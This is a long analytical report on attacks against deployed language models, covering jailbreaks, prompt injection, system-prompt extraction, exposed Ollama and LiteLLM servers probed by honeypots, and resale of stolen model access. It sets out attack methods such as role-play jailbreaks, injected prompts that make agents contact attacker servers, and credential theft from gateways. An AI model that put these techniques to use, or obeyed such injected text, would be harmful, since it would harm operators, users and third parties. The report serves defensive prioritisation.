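# Where attacks on deployed language models concentrate, and how to allocate safety effort

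## Deployment contexts, attackers and two ways to set priorities

Language models now run inside products such as customer-service chatbots, coding assistants, search tools for a company's private documents, and software that browses the web or sends email for its users. All of these attract attackers, who may want a discount, instructions the model is meant to withhold, a stranger's files or free computing time. The damage depends heavily on what the product can do. Defenders (the firms that train the models, the businesses that run them and the public bodies that test them) never have enough time to protect everything equally, so they need a way to decide what to protect first.

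Two deployments show why that decision is hard. One is the chatbot on a small shop's website, which any stranger can open and prod, every day, at no cost. Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, recounts what happened to one British business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it, until at 80 percent the chatbot generated a coupon code. The customer placed an order worth more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. (The only source for the story is a Reddit post from February 2026.)

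The other is Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. About 150 organizations received an early preview in April 2026, according to TechSpot, and users have since reported more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. An attacker with the same access could look for flaws in other people's systems. Anthropic at first considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

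A safety team with one free hour might have to choose between two deployments. One is a shop's chatbot, which strangers probe daily and which can, at worst, embarrass the shop. The other is a model that hardly anyone can reach but that could help someone break into critical infrastructure. The shopkeeper never faces this choice, but a developer whose models serve both kinds of customer does, and so does a government institute deciding what to test.

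### One model, several deployments

A *deployment context* is a model together with its interface, users, data, tools and permissions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses a similar idea with six elements: the model, the software that assembles its prompts, the data it can reach, its tools, its authority, and the people who oversee it and respond when something goes wrong. Two products can use the same model but differ in the other five elements. The survey rates a public chatbot without tools as a medium priority because many people can reach it but it can do little outside the conversation. It rates an assistant with access to email, a calendar and a browser as a high priority because a stranger's message or web page can set off actions under the user's authority. The researchers based these ratings on judgement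 rather than measurement.

Anthropic's products are a real example of this split. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organizations get direct access. The same capabilities also power a third product, Claude Security, which every enterprise customer can use. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next version, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations to apply for Mythos through verification programmes in the life sciences and cybersecurity.

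*Capability* here means what a model can do, including the worst harm it could cause or help to cause. *Exposure* means how often adversaries try to attack a given deployment in a given period. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying capability, but their exposure could differ enormously. Anyone can try to get past Fable's safeguards, whereas an attacker who wants Mythos must first pass the vetting or take over the account of someone who has. (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "exposure" differently, for the number of users, documents, tools and channels that can reach a system. A server can be reachable from the whole internet and still see few attacks, so it helps to keep the two apart.)

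Risk depends on a deployment's permissions as well as its model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size does. For example, the British shop's chatbot had no authority to issue discounts, and the checkout system rejected the code. If the owner had connected the chatbot to the discount system, the same hour of conversation would have produced a working coupon without any change to the model.

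### Four positions from which people attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard American reference on the subject. It sorts attackers by what they control: the queries sent to a model, the documents it will read, its parameters, or its training data. Tampering with training data mostly happens before deployment, so it matters less here. Sorting by control puts every hostile user in one group, but priorities should also depend on who gets hurt. The four positions below therefore take into account both what attackers control and whom they harm.

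**A user who misuses the model against others** wants help with something harmful, such as a phishing campaign or malware. The victims are third parties who may never have used the product. Developers train models to refuse many such requests, and a *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. For example, a user asks a chatbot to play a character with no rules, then asks the character the forbidden question. Vassilev and colleagues give two general reasons why jailbreaks work. Some make the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Others phrase the request in a form, such as a rare language, that the model understands but its safety training never covered.

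People can misuse a language model without a jailbreak. They can split some harmful projects into requests that look innocent, or they can retrain an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, until it stops refusing.

**A user may attack the application's operator**, the business that put the chatbot online. Operators steer a model with written instructions that users normally don't see, and *direct prompt injection* is user input that overrides those instructions. The Decoder reported that users of a US Chevrolet dealership's chatbot posed as the manager, and that in one case the chatbot offered a 2024 Tahoe for one dollar and confirmed that the offer was legally binding. Other users try to extract the instructions, which may contain trade secrets. Vassilev and colleagues cite a set of experiments in which a few fixed questions recovered more than 60 percent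 of the hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the developer's rules about harmful content, while in a direct prompt injection the user tries to get around the operator's rules about what the product is for. A single message can be both.

**An outsider can plant text for the model to read** without ever opening the product. In this attack, called *indirect prompt injection*, the outsider hides instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. A typical example is an email whose text tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward private messages to the sender. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should follow as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed is often the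 model's own user, who may only have asked for a summary.

The danger grows when the model is an *agent*, meaning it takes actions through tools, such as browsing, running code or sending email. When planted text misleads a plain chatbot, the user gets a bad answer, but an agent that books trips by searching airline sites and filling in payment forms may be misled into making a bad purchase.

**An intruder who attacks the server** may not need to write a prompt, because the machines and software around a model have ordinary security holes. The *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas*, a collection of cases from the security firm Intrinsec, includes attacks on Langflow, a platform for building AI applications, in which people without a login could write files of their choice onto exposed servers. Such intrusions harm the operator and often the users. In another of Intrinsec's cases, a chat app had left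 its database open, and an independent researcher could reportedly access about 300 million messages from 25 million people.

A *gateway* is software that routes requests to several model providers and holds the keys to them. It is an especially attractive target for intruders because one break-in can open several paid accounts. Intrinsec attributes a compromise of the software supply chain of LiteLLM, one such gateway, to a criminal group called TeamPCP. Much of what researchers know about intruders comes from *honeypots*, decoy systems that record who attacks them and how. A researcher might, for instance, put a fake model server online with no password and log every command it receives. Honeypots have no legitimate users, so almost every visit is informative.

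A criminal, a spy, a bored teenager or a disgruntled employee could take up any of these positions, and a patient attacker can move between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang sketch an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for an agent to read it, and uses the agent's behaviour to gain further access.

### Expected loss

To compare such different attacks, defenders need a common scale. A simple one is expected loss over some period, say a year:

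**expected loss = attack attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success**

The number of attempts measures the deployment's exposure. The share that succeed depends on the attackers' skill and the defences, and it means little without a definition of success. A test report may count an offensive paragraph written by a model and an unauthorized email sent by an agent as one successful attack each. Loss per success is whatever the victims lose, such as money, privacy or physical safety.

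Losses also depend on factors outside the model, such as the law. Hinojosa argues that businesses should be responsible for what their chatbots promise, and cites a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. Nobody had attacked that chatbot, but where courts take this view, tricking a chatbot into making a promise could also cost its operator more, unless the customer's own conduct defeats the claim. It probably would if the customer had spent an hour haggling with the chatbot.

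*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more general version of the formula. The risk from one type of attack is the probability that it exploits a weakness times the resulting damage, summed over all the weaknesses it can reach. Total risk is a weighted sum over attack types, where the weights can reflect how frequent each type is. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list more factors, including how mature the defences are and whether the operator could reconstruct an incident afterwards. They do not say how to combine these factors, so their list is more useful as a checklist than for calculating risk.

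Some invented figures illustrate the simple version. Suppose strangers make 1,000 attempts a year on the shop's chatbot, 2 percent succeed, and each success costs £50. The expected loss is £1,000 a year. Now suppose the restricted model faces ten attempts a year, of which one in a thousand succeeds. If a success would cost £100,000, the expected loss is again £1,000 a year. If a success would cost £1 billion, the expected loss is £10 million a year. The comparison depends on the size of a loss that nobody has yet observed, and real values for the other factors are also hard to get.

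### Two rules for dividing effort

Because the full calculation is so difficult, defenders tend to lean on whichever factor they think they know best. That gives two rules.

*Exposure-weighted allocation* divides safety effort according to where attacks occur. Its defenders can accept that some attacks are worse than others. Their main reason is that the formula multiplies everything else by the number of attempts, so a weakness that nobody attacks causes no loss from attackers, however severe it is, and time spent fixing it prevents none. Attacks also leave records, so a team can see what adversaries are after, put up a defence and find out within weeks whether it helped. By contrast, there is no limit to the catastrophes a team could imagine, and preparing for them could use up any budget.

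Some of the security industry already works partly this way. Meiri (2026) reports in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, reordered its list for language-model applications in 2026 based on real incidents and deployment trends. Prompt injection stayed first. (Meiri works for Akamai, which sells a firewall for such applications.) Intrinsec similarly examined 36 public cases, 20 of them real incidents and the rest research demonstrations. It found the most cases in software supply chains and in the abuse of agents and their tools, and took that as a hint about where the most important risks lie. Under this rule, the free hour goes to the shop's chatbot or to whatever else attackers are currently targeting.

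*Capability-weighted allocation* divides safety effort according to how dangerous the model's abilities are, mainly because loss per success can vary far more than the other factors, from the price of a coupon to an irreversible disaster. If the first successful attack is the disaster, a defender who waits for attack counts learns of the problem too late. A low count can also be misleading, because few people attack a restricted model when few can reach it. Access can expand quickly. Axios notes that Anthropic went from allowing in only a handful of organizations to releasing a public version in less than three months. Safeguards for the public version had to be in place before its release. Under this rule, the hour therefore goes to the Mythos-class model, even if its logs contain few attacks.

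Anthropic gave a reason of this kind when it released Fable 5.1. The company chose a wider safety margin against cyber misuse because the model's cyber capabilities had increased, and it accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. At release, it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak of the model.

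## Model servers and gateways left open to the internet

Anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can run an open-weight model. Many people use Ollama, a free program that downloads models and answers requests for them over a network. Ollama has no built-in password check. An ordinary installation is safe enough because it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. But *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the official version for Docker, a common way of packaging server software, accepts outside connections if the owner follows the standard instructions. It also notes that tutorials routinely tell people to turn on outside access. Unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can then use the model, delete it or load another.

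Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for such servers every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, but 26.4 percent appeared on only one day, and the median address was visible on five days. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys, found a similar total of 175,108 servers over 293 days. About 23,000 of these persisted and accounted for most of the sightings. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, listed nearly 20,000.

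The six-figure totals consist mostly of addresses that have since stopped responding, so around 20,000 is a better estimate of how many targets an attacker can reach on a given day. NewMaxx (2026) relays a claim by the security firm Cyera that roughly 300,000 Ollama servers were open in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the daily scans.

Most of these servers run small models. The model that Xu and colleagues saw most often takes up 271 megabytes, and SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for ordinary hardware. SentinelLABS also reports that 48 percent of the servers advertise "tool-calling", which it considers the most serious risk they pose. That may overstate the risk, because the label means that a model can produce requests to use a tool, and an owner still has to connect a tool before those requests have any effect.

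### Finding a server and learning what it runs

Attackers can easily find these machines because Shodan and Censys publish lists of them. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), a study for Pillar Security, found that attack attempts begin within hours after a server appears in such a list.

Between February 22 and June 3, 2026, Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security firm, ran honeypots that imitated Ollama, the gateway LiteLLM, and two programs for running AI applications and agents. Visitors typically checked that the server was running, then found out which models it had, then tested what those models could do.

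The liveness checks were usually a single word, such as "hi" or "ping". Zenity Labs counted roughly 60,000 liveness and software version checks from only 235 addresses. Most visitors identified the models by requesting the server's list of them (about 31,000 requests from around 1,000 addresses). A few asked the model itself, with questions like "who are you?" in more than four languages (446 requests from 57 addresses). The tests of ability included sums, attempts to list the server's files, and requests for the model's hidden instructions.

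A handful of machines produced much of this traffic, with two addresses sending about 44,000 requests between them. One sent exactly 2,619 greetings to each of eight models. The other sent about 23,000 greetings to 31 models behind the LiteLLM decoy while trying 40 different keys, including the default key, which some owners never change.

Zenity Labs acknowledges that security researchers scan the internet in the same way. It still judged the activity malicious overall, partly because of the volume and partly because other security services had already flagged nine of the ten busiest addresses. Only the flags are decent evidence, since a researcher's script can send 20,000 greetings as easily as a criminal's can.

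GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, had to make the same judgement about its own Ollama honeypots and came to a different answer for each of two campaigns. The honeypots captured 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, 62 addresses in 27 countries tried to make the decoys connect to outside servers, which would prove that a flaw was present. GreyNoise concluded that these were "probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters", people who look for flaws in return for a reward, because the callback technique is standard in that line of work. (It also thought the scale, including 1,688 sessions in 48 hours around Christmas, pushed the boundaries of legitimate research.)

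The other campaign began on December 28, when two IP addresses started probing for more than 73 models. In eleven days they generated 80,469 sessions, 88 percent of all those GreyNoise recorded. They asked harmless questions, such as how many states the United States has. Such questions reveal whether a model is answering and don't set off alarms. The models they probed for included commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which nobody can run on a private server. GreyNoise inferred that the campaign's operators were looking for badly configured gateways that would give them free access to paid accounts. Both addresses had a long record of exploiting other software, and GreyNoise attributed the campaign to a professional criminal or spy building a target list.

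A defender would count 91,403 attacks on AI servers by session but only two by campaign, and one of those campaigns was probably not criminal.

### What the Ollure decoys recorded

The most detailed account of this traffic comes from Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark. They built a honeypot called Ollure, which looks like an Ollama server but has no language model behind it. Two of their four decoys gave fixed replies. The other two kept track of each visitor during a session and could answer simple requests, such as a sum or an instruction to repeat a word. For 84 days, from June 29 to September 20, 2026, the researchers ran one decoy of each type on a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and one of each on a university network.

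The decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Of these, 79.36 percent were only for information about the service or its models. Another 56,063, or 19 percent, were for a model to process text, and the remaining 3,983 were attempts to download, create, upload or delete a model.

Even the 56,063 requests sent to a model were mostly tests. More than half were arithmetic problems. Others asked the model to repeat a number, reverse a string of letters or say hello, and 4,148 tried to extract information about the model or the machine. Elzer and colleagues classed only 19 prompts (about one in 3,000) as toxic, such as a request for a methamphetamine recipe, and found only 51 coding requests.

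The count of 19 harmful requests may understate how many visitors wanted harmful answers. Someone planning to ask a harmful question would probably test the server first, and Ollure's canned replies might have led them to leave. Some visitors were clearly interested in models without safeguards, since 501 of the download requests named "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models with parameters altered to stop them refusing. But even these visitors hardly ever followed up with a harmful question. If people commonly looked for open servers to get harmful answers, Ollure should have received more than 19 such requests in 84 days.

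The totals also depend heavily on the decoys' design. The two simpler decoys received 203,303 requests and the two more responsive ones 87,584, although about the same number of addresses visited each pair (1,799 and 1,859). Elzer and colleagues associate the difference with automated retries, since a program may resend a request if the response is inadequate. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the study's total, while the median visitor sent two or three.

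Estimates of exposure depend on which requests count as attacks. Over the study, each decoy received an average of about 870 requests a day, of which about 12 were attempts to change the server's models. Both figures are valid, but a budget weighted by exposure would give these servers more than 70 times the priority if it used the larger one.

### Breaking in

A small part of the Ollure traffic was plainly hostile. In 55 download requests, the sender gave a file's location in place of a model's name, such as the location of a file holding cloud passwords or login keys. Other visitors tried to make the server fetch pages from its own internal network, where cloud machines keep temporary credentials. Some hid a cryptocurrency miner's installer in the settings of a new model. One campaign, from a Russian internet provider, tried a list of known flaws, but the list included catalogue numbers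 that don't exist or belong to something else, which suggests the tool was carelessly assembled.

A few visitors tried to reach the server's users. In 29 attempts, they gave an altered model the name of a familiar one, so that people might use it without noticing the change. Another 27 requests inserted text asking for a Bitcoin donation. One persona, "Drakonchik", had instructions to tell people that it had a soul and to recruit students for an institute of "sovereign AI".

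Owners rarely fix the flaws that such visitors look for. Xu and colleagues tracked servers running software old enough to contain any of five known flaws. Depending on the flaw, between 0.43 and 2.90 percent had upgraded by the end of the study. The proportion of vulnerable servers fell for most of the flaws, but mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software. Attackers are much quicker, and Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* reports exploitation within one day of a flaw's publication.

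The same speed is more worrying when the target is a gateway like LiteLLM, which holds keys to several paid accounts. One expert quoted by SC Media warns that it also holds "the actual prompts and responses", so an intruder might read whatever employees have typed. In April 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers disclosed a flaw in how it checked keys. An outsider without an account could use the flaw to read the gateway's database and perhaps change it, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security firm Sysdig saw the first attempt 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory appeared in a public database. Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-42208* reports that the attacker targeted the three tables that held the keys issued to users, the credentials for model providers, and the gateway's configuration.

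*Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, by the cloud security company Wiz, shows what attackers do once they gain access. Wiz ran honeypots that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several agent frameworks. It points out that a gateway may have permissions in its owner's cloud account and connections to internal tools, as well as the keys to models. Agent frameworks attract attackers because the frameworks accept text from outside and act on it.

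Attackers exploited two flaws in the LiteLLM decoys. One made part of the gateway accept invalid login tokens. The other let a feature for testing new tool connections run any command it received. Attackers used it to install a cryptocurrency miner, then returned a valid response so the test would appear to succeed. Wiz adds that other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this flaw with a second one, so victims could also lose access to their files.

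On the agent frameworks, attackers sent prompts designed to make an agent contact a server that they controlled. If the contact came, they knew the agent would run commands for them, and in the successful cases they went on to install a miner. This is direct prompt injection, though the person typing was a stranger rather than a customer. (Wiz saw the commands that the agents ran but didn't capture the prompts, so its account of their wording is a reconstruction.)

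Some intruders knew the software well. Some read LiteLLM's master key from the memory of the running program, because the key isn't stored in a file. Another intruder hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Anthropic's coding tool, where an administrator might overlook it. Wiz doesn't say how often each method was used, so its study is better evidence of the kinds of attacks gateways face than of their frequency.

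### Selling someone else's model access

Attackers can make money by mining cryptocurrency on any compromised server. *LLMjacking*, the theft of access to language models for personal use or resale, can bring in much more because access to the best models is expensive and the bill goes to the victim.

Cohen and Fogel traced one such business from scanning to sale. Their honeypots captured 35,000 sessions from several groups of attackers over 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. In the operation they named Bizarre Bazaar, scanners first listed open servers. Between two and eight hours later on average, a machine linked to a website called silver.inc tested those servers by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. Silver.inc then advertised access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60 percent. It found customers on Discord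 and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal.

The address that Cohen and Fogel identify as the tester is also one of the two addresses behind GreyNoise's larger campaign, where it accounted for 30,514 sessions. Pillar and GreyNoise were probably watching the same business, so adding their totals would count some of its activity twice. By late January, 60 percent of Pillar's traffic came from a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other tools. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and the resale operation.

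Other sellers use stolen keys instead of open servers. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a grey market of "transfer stations", websites that resell access to well-known models, often through Chinese-language marketplaces. Their operators need many cheap keys, which attackers collect through phishing, accidentally published code, and compromised software packages. In some of Unit 42's cases, a transfer station was using exposed credentials within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before the victim stopped it.

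*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes the same trade from the victims' side. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day in some incidents. Some criminals now specialize in breaking in and others in reselling. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several cases the victim had never activated a language model and the intruders switched the service on. One attacker watched the victim's billing page to see how much the theft was costing.

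Reselling stolen access can be profitable even at a discount because the victim pays for the usage. One service offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a legitimate plan costs $100 to $250, according to Tredger (2026) in *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*. Google's researchers linked that service to an attacker who made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left a victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The security firm CrowdStrike recorded a faster attack, with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, according to Shivam (2026) in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*.

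Nobody knows how common such losses are. The large bills come from companies that called in specialists. A firm that lost $500 probably didn't, so small losses are probably underreported. An engineer at the security company ESET told Tredger that LLMjacking is still niche and that there is little data on it for South Africa. But Google expects criminals to favour it over hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and even infrequent attacks can create a large expected loss for a business that can lose $100,000 in a day.

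### How much the model matters to an intruder

These attacks seem to be a strong argument for ignoring model capability when allocating safety effort. The targets are mostly small models that could do little harm whoever used them. Intruders steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency, neither of which requires a model. When they scan for servers, they can't choose targets by capability because they don't yet know what each server runs.

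But attackers next try to find out which model they have reached. Wiz observed intruders asking a gateway which model was answering, and explains that the answer helps them decide whether to steal the key, use up the account's quota or move on. Zenity Labs similarly says of open servers that "a large, capable, or uncensored model is a prize in itself". The two busiest addresses GreyNoise recorded tried the names of every major model family. Capability probably matters to attackers, since they send tens of thousands of requests to learn which models are available.

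Prices are further evidence of this. Unit 42 attributes the growth of transfer stations to the soaring cost of the most advanced models and to restrictions on who may use them in some regions. There is no comparable market for a 271-megabyte model that anyone can download for free. Some sellers may also pass off weaker models as stronger ones. Elzer and colleagues recorded 172 requests that told the decoy to pretend to be one of two much stronger models, and Unit 42 warns that customers of transfer stations may get a worse model than they paid for. The researchers don't connect the two findings, but a reseller who wanted to deceive customers this way with a hijacked server would need instructions of that sort.

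A model's capability has little effect on how many strangers contact its server, but it affects what they do after the first few questions and can greatly increase the loss if they succeed. An attacker who gains access to a free model on a spare computer might use up some electricity and processor time, while a stolen key to a leading commercial model has cost some companies a million dollars.

Resellers care about a model's capability because it affects what customers will pay for, whereas capability-weighted allocation is based on fear of disaster. Unit 42 says that many of the customers are developers looking for cheap access. A model could be excellent at writing software, and so worth stealing, without being much use to someone planning a biological attack.

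The two reasons overlap in some cases. Zenity Labs saw attackers try to use hijacked servers to run autonomous hacking agents, once against a live website. Ollure recorded no attacks on third parties, but it had no model that could have carried one out. John Hultquist, Google Threat Intelligence Group's chief analyst, told Sugue that securing these resources would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Where a developer restricts a dangerous model to vetted organizations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, a stolen key could give a thief the organization's access, so the vetting would depend on how well each organization protects its keys. A gateway that holds such a key deserves protection even if no attacks appear in its logs.

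For most open servers, though, the remedy doesn't depend on the model. Cohen and Fogel say that requiring a login would stop opportunistic resellers. For stolen keys, Unit 42 recommends spending limits and credentials that expire quickly. Training a model to refuse harmful requests would do nothing about a stolen key or a miner, so the work falls mainly to the people who run the servers and those who write or host the software, rather than to the developers who train the models.

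So few owners install updates that few are likely to act on a warning. Xu and colleagues suggest that hosting companies alert their customers and change the settings that leave servers open. Ten companies account for almost 47 percent of the sightings in their study, so changes by those companies could protect thousands of servers. The rest, which include many machines on home connections, would be harder to reach.

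## Public chatbots attacked by their own users

Attacking a public chatbot takes much less effort than finding an open server or stealing a key. The company puts the chatbot on its website for strangers to use. A failed attempt usually has no consequences for the visitor, and replies come within seconds, so a visitor who is refused can reword the request and try again. If the service doesn't require an account, the operator can't easily ban anyone, or even tell whether ten attempts came from ten people or one.

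People also share jailbreaks that work. In 2023 the website JailbreakChat let visitors upload jailbreaks and vote on them (Piet, Chow and colleagues, *JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025). It collected reusable passages of text that work with almost any forbidden question. From April 2023 to May 2024, Zhao, Ren and colleagues ran a free chatbot that required no account. Many of their visitors' jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts circulating online (*WildChat*, 2024). One of these, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times from only 211 internet addresses.

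Sharing helps defenders too, because a text that thousands of people paste is easy to recognize. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on a month of jailbreaks and found that the share it missed grew from 0.2 to 5.5 percent over nine months, as new ones appeared. When they retrained it every week on its own labels, it missed only 0.3 percent while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. (They partly simulated the flow of attacks from JailbreakChat's vote counts, so live traffic could be harder.)

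### What visitors want

Many visitors are curious about what a chatbot will say, and many want erotica. Zhao and colleagues counted 9,845 uses of the seven most prominent jailbreaks in about a million conversations. Three prompts with plainly sexual names accounted for two-thirds of those uses. General assistants also attract people who want help with cybercrime, and developers ban accounts for it, but a shop's support chatbot is of little use to such people.

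Other visitors want to embarrass the company. Trust Me I'm Human's *How an AI Concierge Cost a Brand $30 Billion* describes a case at the parcel firm DPD. After DPD's chatbot failed at a customer's request, the customer told it to exaggerate its hatred of DPD. The chatbot swore and called DPD the worst delivery company in the world. The customer posted screenshots, and DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot the same day.

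Some people use companies' public chatbots to get a language model without paying for one, which resembles LLMjacking on a tiny scale. CX Foundation (2026) reports that users have steered Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, away from shopping, and reproduces a March 2026 post that recommends Amazon's customer support as a way to use Claude for free. A developer named Dezendorf built ChipotlAI, a tool meant to send coding questions through the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot, though Chipotle has denied that the chatbot can write code. A law professor quoted in Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* doubts that Chipotle's terms of use allow this, but says that damages in such cases are difficult to quantify.

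A few users want discounts. In December 2023, Chris Bakke got the Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to accept a dollar for a Tahoe. The dealership refused the sale and took the chatbot down, according to PYMNTS's *In the GenAI Era, Why Are Customer Service Chatbots Dumb?* The customer who talked the British shop's chatbot into an 80 percent discount threatened to go to small claims court, KOCPC reports. The owner said honouring the offer would have meant losing thousands of pounds.

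Air Canada lost more than either business, though nobody attacked its chatbot. The tribunal awarded its customer C$650.88 plus interest and fees, according to Tom's Guide's *Air Canada tried to claim it wasn't responsible*. A shop worried about its chatbot's promises may therefore save more money by making the chatbot's answers accurate than by making it harder to trick.

The visitors who can do the most damage want data or accounts. They may want the operator's hidden instructions, which any chatbot that has them could reveal. They may also want other customers' records, which a chatbot can reveal only if the operator has given it access to them.

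### How often people try

Jailbreak attempts make up a small share of the messages in public chat logs, though estimates of that share differ widely. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 English conversations for typical jailbreak phrases. The conversations came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The search flagged 0.43 percent of users' messages, or about 0.35 percent after correcting for false alarms. Two-thirds of the flagged messages were exact repeats of earlier ones. Attempts to pressure the model, which include jailbreaks, were about twice as common in the first message of a conversation as in the second, so many of these users probably had a prompt ready before they started.

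In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) labelled about 5 percent of 2.2 million conversations as jailbreaks. Their data included the same Arena logs. Zeng and colleagues' 6,403 flagged messages came from at most 0.8 percent of the conversations they searched, so Creo and colleagues' estimate is at least six times as high.

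Most of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Creo and colleagues counted any conversation in which the user's text scored as toxic, so their method would include someone who swears at a chatbot over a wrong answer and miss a politely worded jailbreak. They also included transcripts from a hacking conference, where people may have been trying to break the models. Zeng and colleagues' phrase list comes closer to measuring jailbreaks, but it misses attempts with unusual wording. The true share of jailbreak attempts in the Arena logs is therefore probably somewhat above 0.35 percent and well below 5 percent.

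The Arena logs date from April to August 2023, so even these recent analyses describe old models and their early users. Newer figures have to come from operators, and few publish any. Britain's Government Digital Service is an exception. Its *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots of a chatbot that answers questions about tax, benefits and visas. Users asked 26,508 questions and made 508 jailbreak attempts, a rate of 1.9 percent. This is several times the rate that Zeng and colleagues found on a site where people go to test models. The team doesn't explain in the post how it identified attempts, so a broader definition could account for some of the difference. A new government chatbot may also be an especially tempting target for pranks.

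*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a far lower number for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers ran a new jailbreak filter on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries for refusal. That figure can include harmless queries flagged by mistake and leaves out any attempts that the filter missed or wasn't designed to catch, so it isn't a count of attempts.

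Surveys add little to this evidence. Gartner (2025) found that 32 percent of organizations had experienced an attack through the prompt of an AI application in the past year. If the GOV.UK rate is at all typical, a public chatbot should see an attempt within its first few hundred questions, so many of the other 68 percent probably had no public chatbot or weren't checking for attacks.

The logs also show that some models attract far more hostile users than others. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models using a separate filter for hateful and harassing text, which mostly caught people asking for toxic content. The filter flagged 7.21 percent of conversations with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open-weight model, but only 0.54 percent of those with Anthropic's claude-1. Most of the variation between models was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied. The researchers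 conclude that models with weak safety training attract such users rather than provoke them. (Some Arena sessions hide the model's name, and the data don't show which, so this explanation is uncertain.)

These users seem to have chosen the models they expected to refuse least, unlike buyers of stolen access, who pay for the most capable ones. A safety team that allocated its effort by exposure alone would have spent much of its time on one of the weakest models on the site.

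Successful attacks can also become less common without a similar fall in attempts. On the free chatbot that Zhao and colleagues ran, the share of toxic replies fell sharply after June 2023, which they attribute mainly to an update of OpenAI's models. Creo and colleagues analysed the same logs and found that users' messages remained about as toxic as before, so the expected loss had probably fallen even though exposure had hardly changed.

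### Are customer-service chatbots attacked the most?

In 2024 Pillar Security published an analysis of attacks on more than 2,000 applications built on language models. Its best-known finding is that customer-service chatbots were the most targeted. AppSec Adventures' *State of Attacks on GenAI*, a blog post that links to a news story about the analysis, says these chatbots made up 57.6 percent of the applications and received 25 percent of the attacks. These percentages are second-hand, and Pillar's own announcement (Sarig, 2024) doesn't mention them.

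If these figures are right, they support nearly the opposite conclusion. Suppose there were 1,000 applications and 1,000 attacks. The 576 customer-service chatbots would receive 250 attacks, or 0.43 each. The other 424 applications would receive 750, or 1.77 each, which is about four times as many. Customer service ranked first largely because there were so many of these chatbots.

A company that sells one filter to every kind of business might care about the total number of attacks, a quarter of which are in customer service. A company deciding which of its own applications to protect needs the rate per application, and ideally the rate per conversation, because a busy chatbot offers more chances to attack than a tool that ten employees use. The percentages don't show how busy the applications were. They also combine everything outside customer service into one group, so one heavily attacked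 category could account for much of the difference between the two groups.

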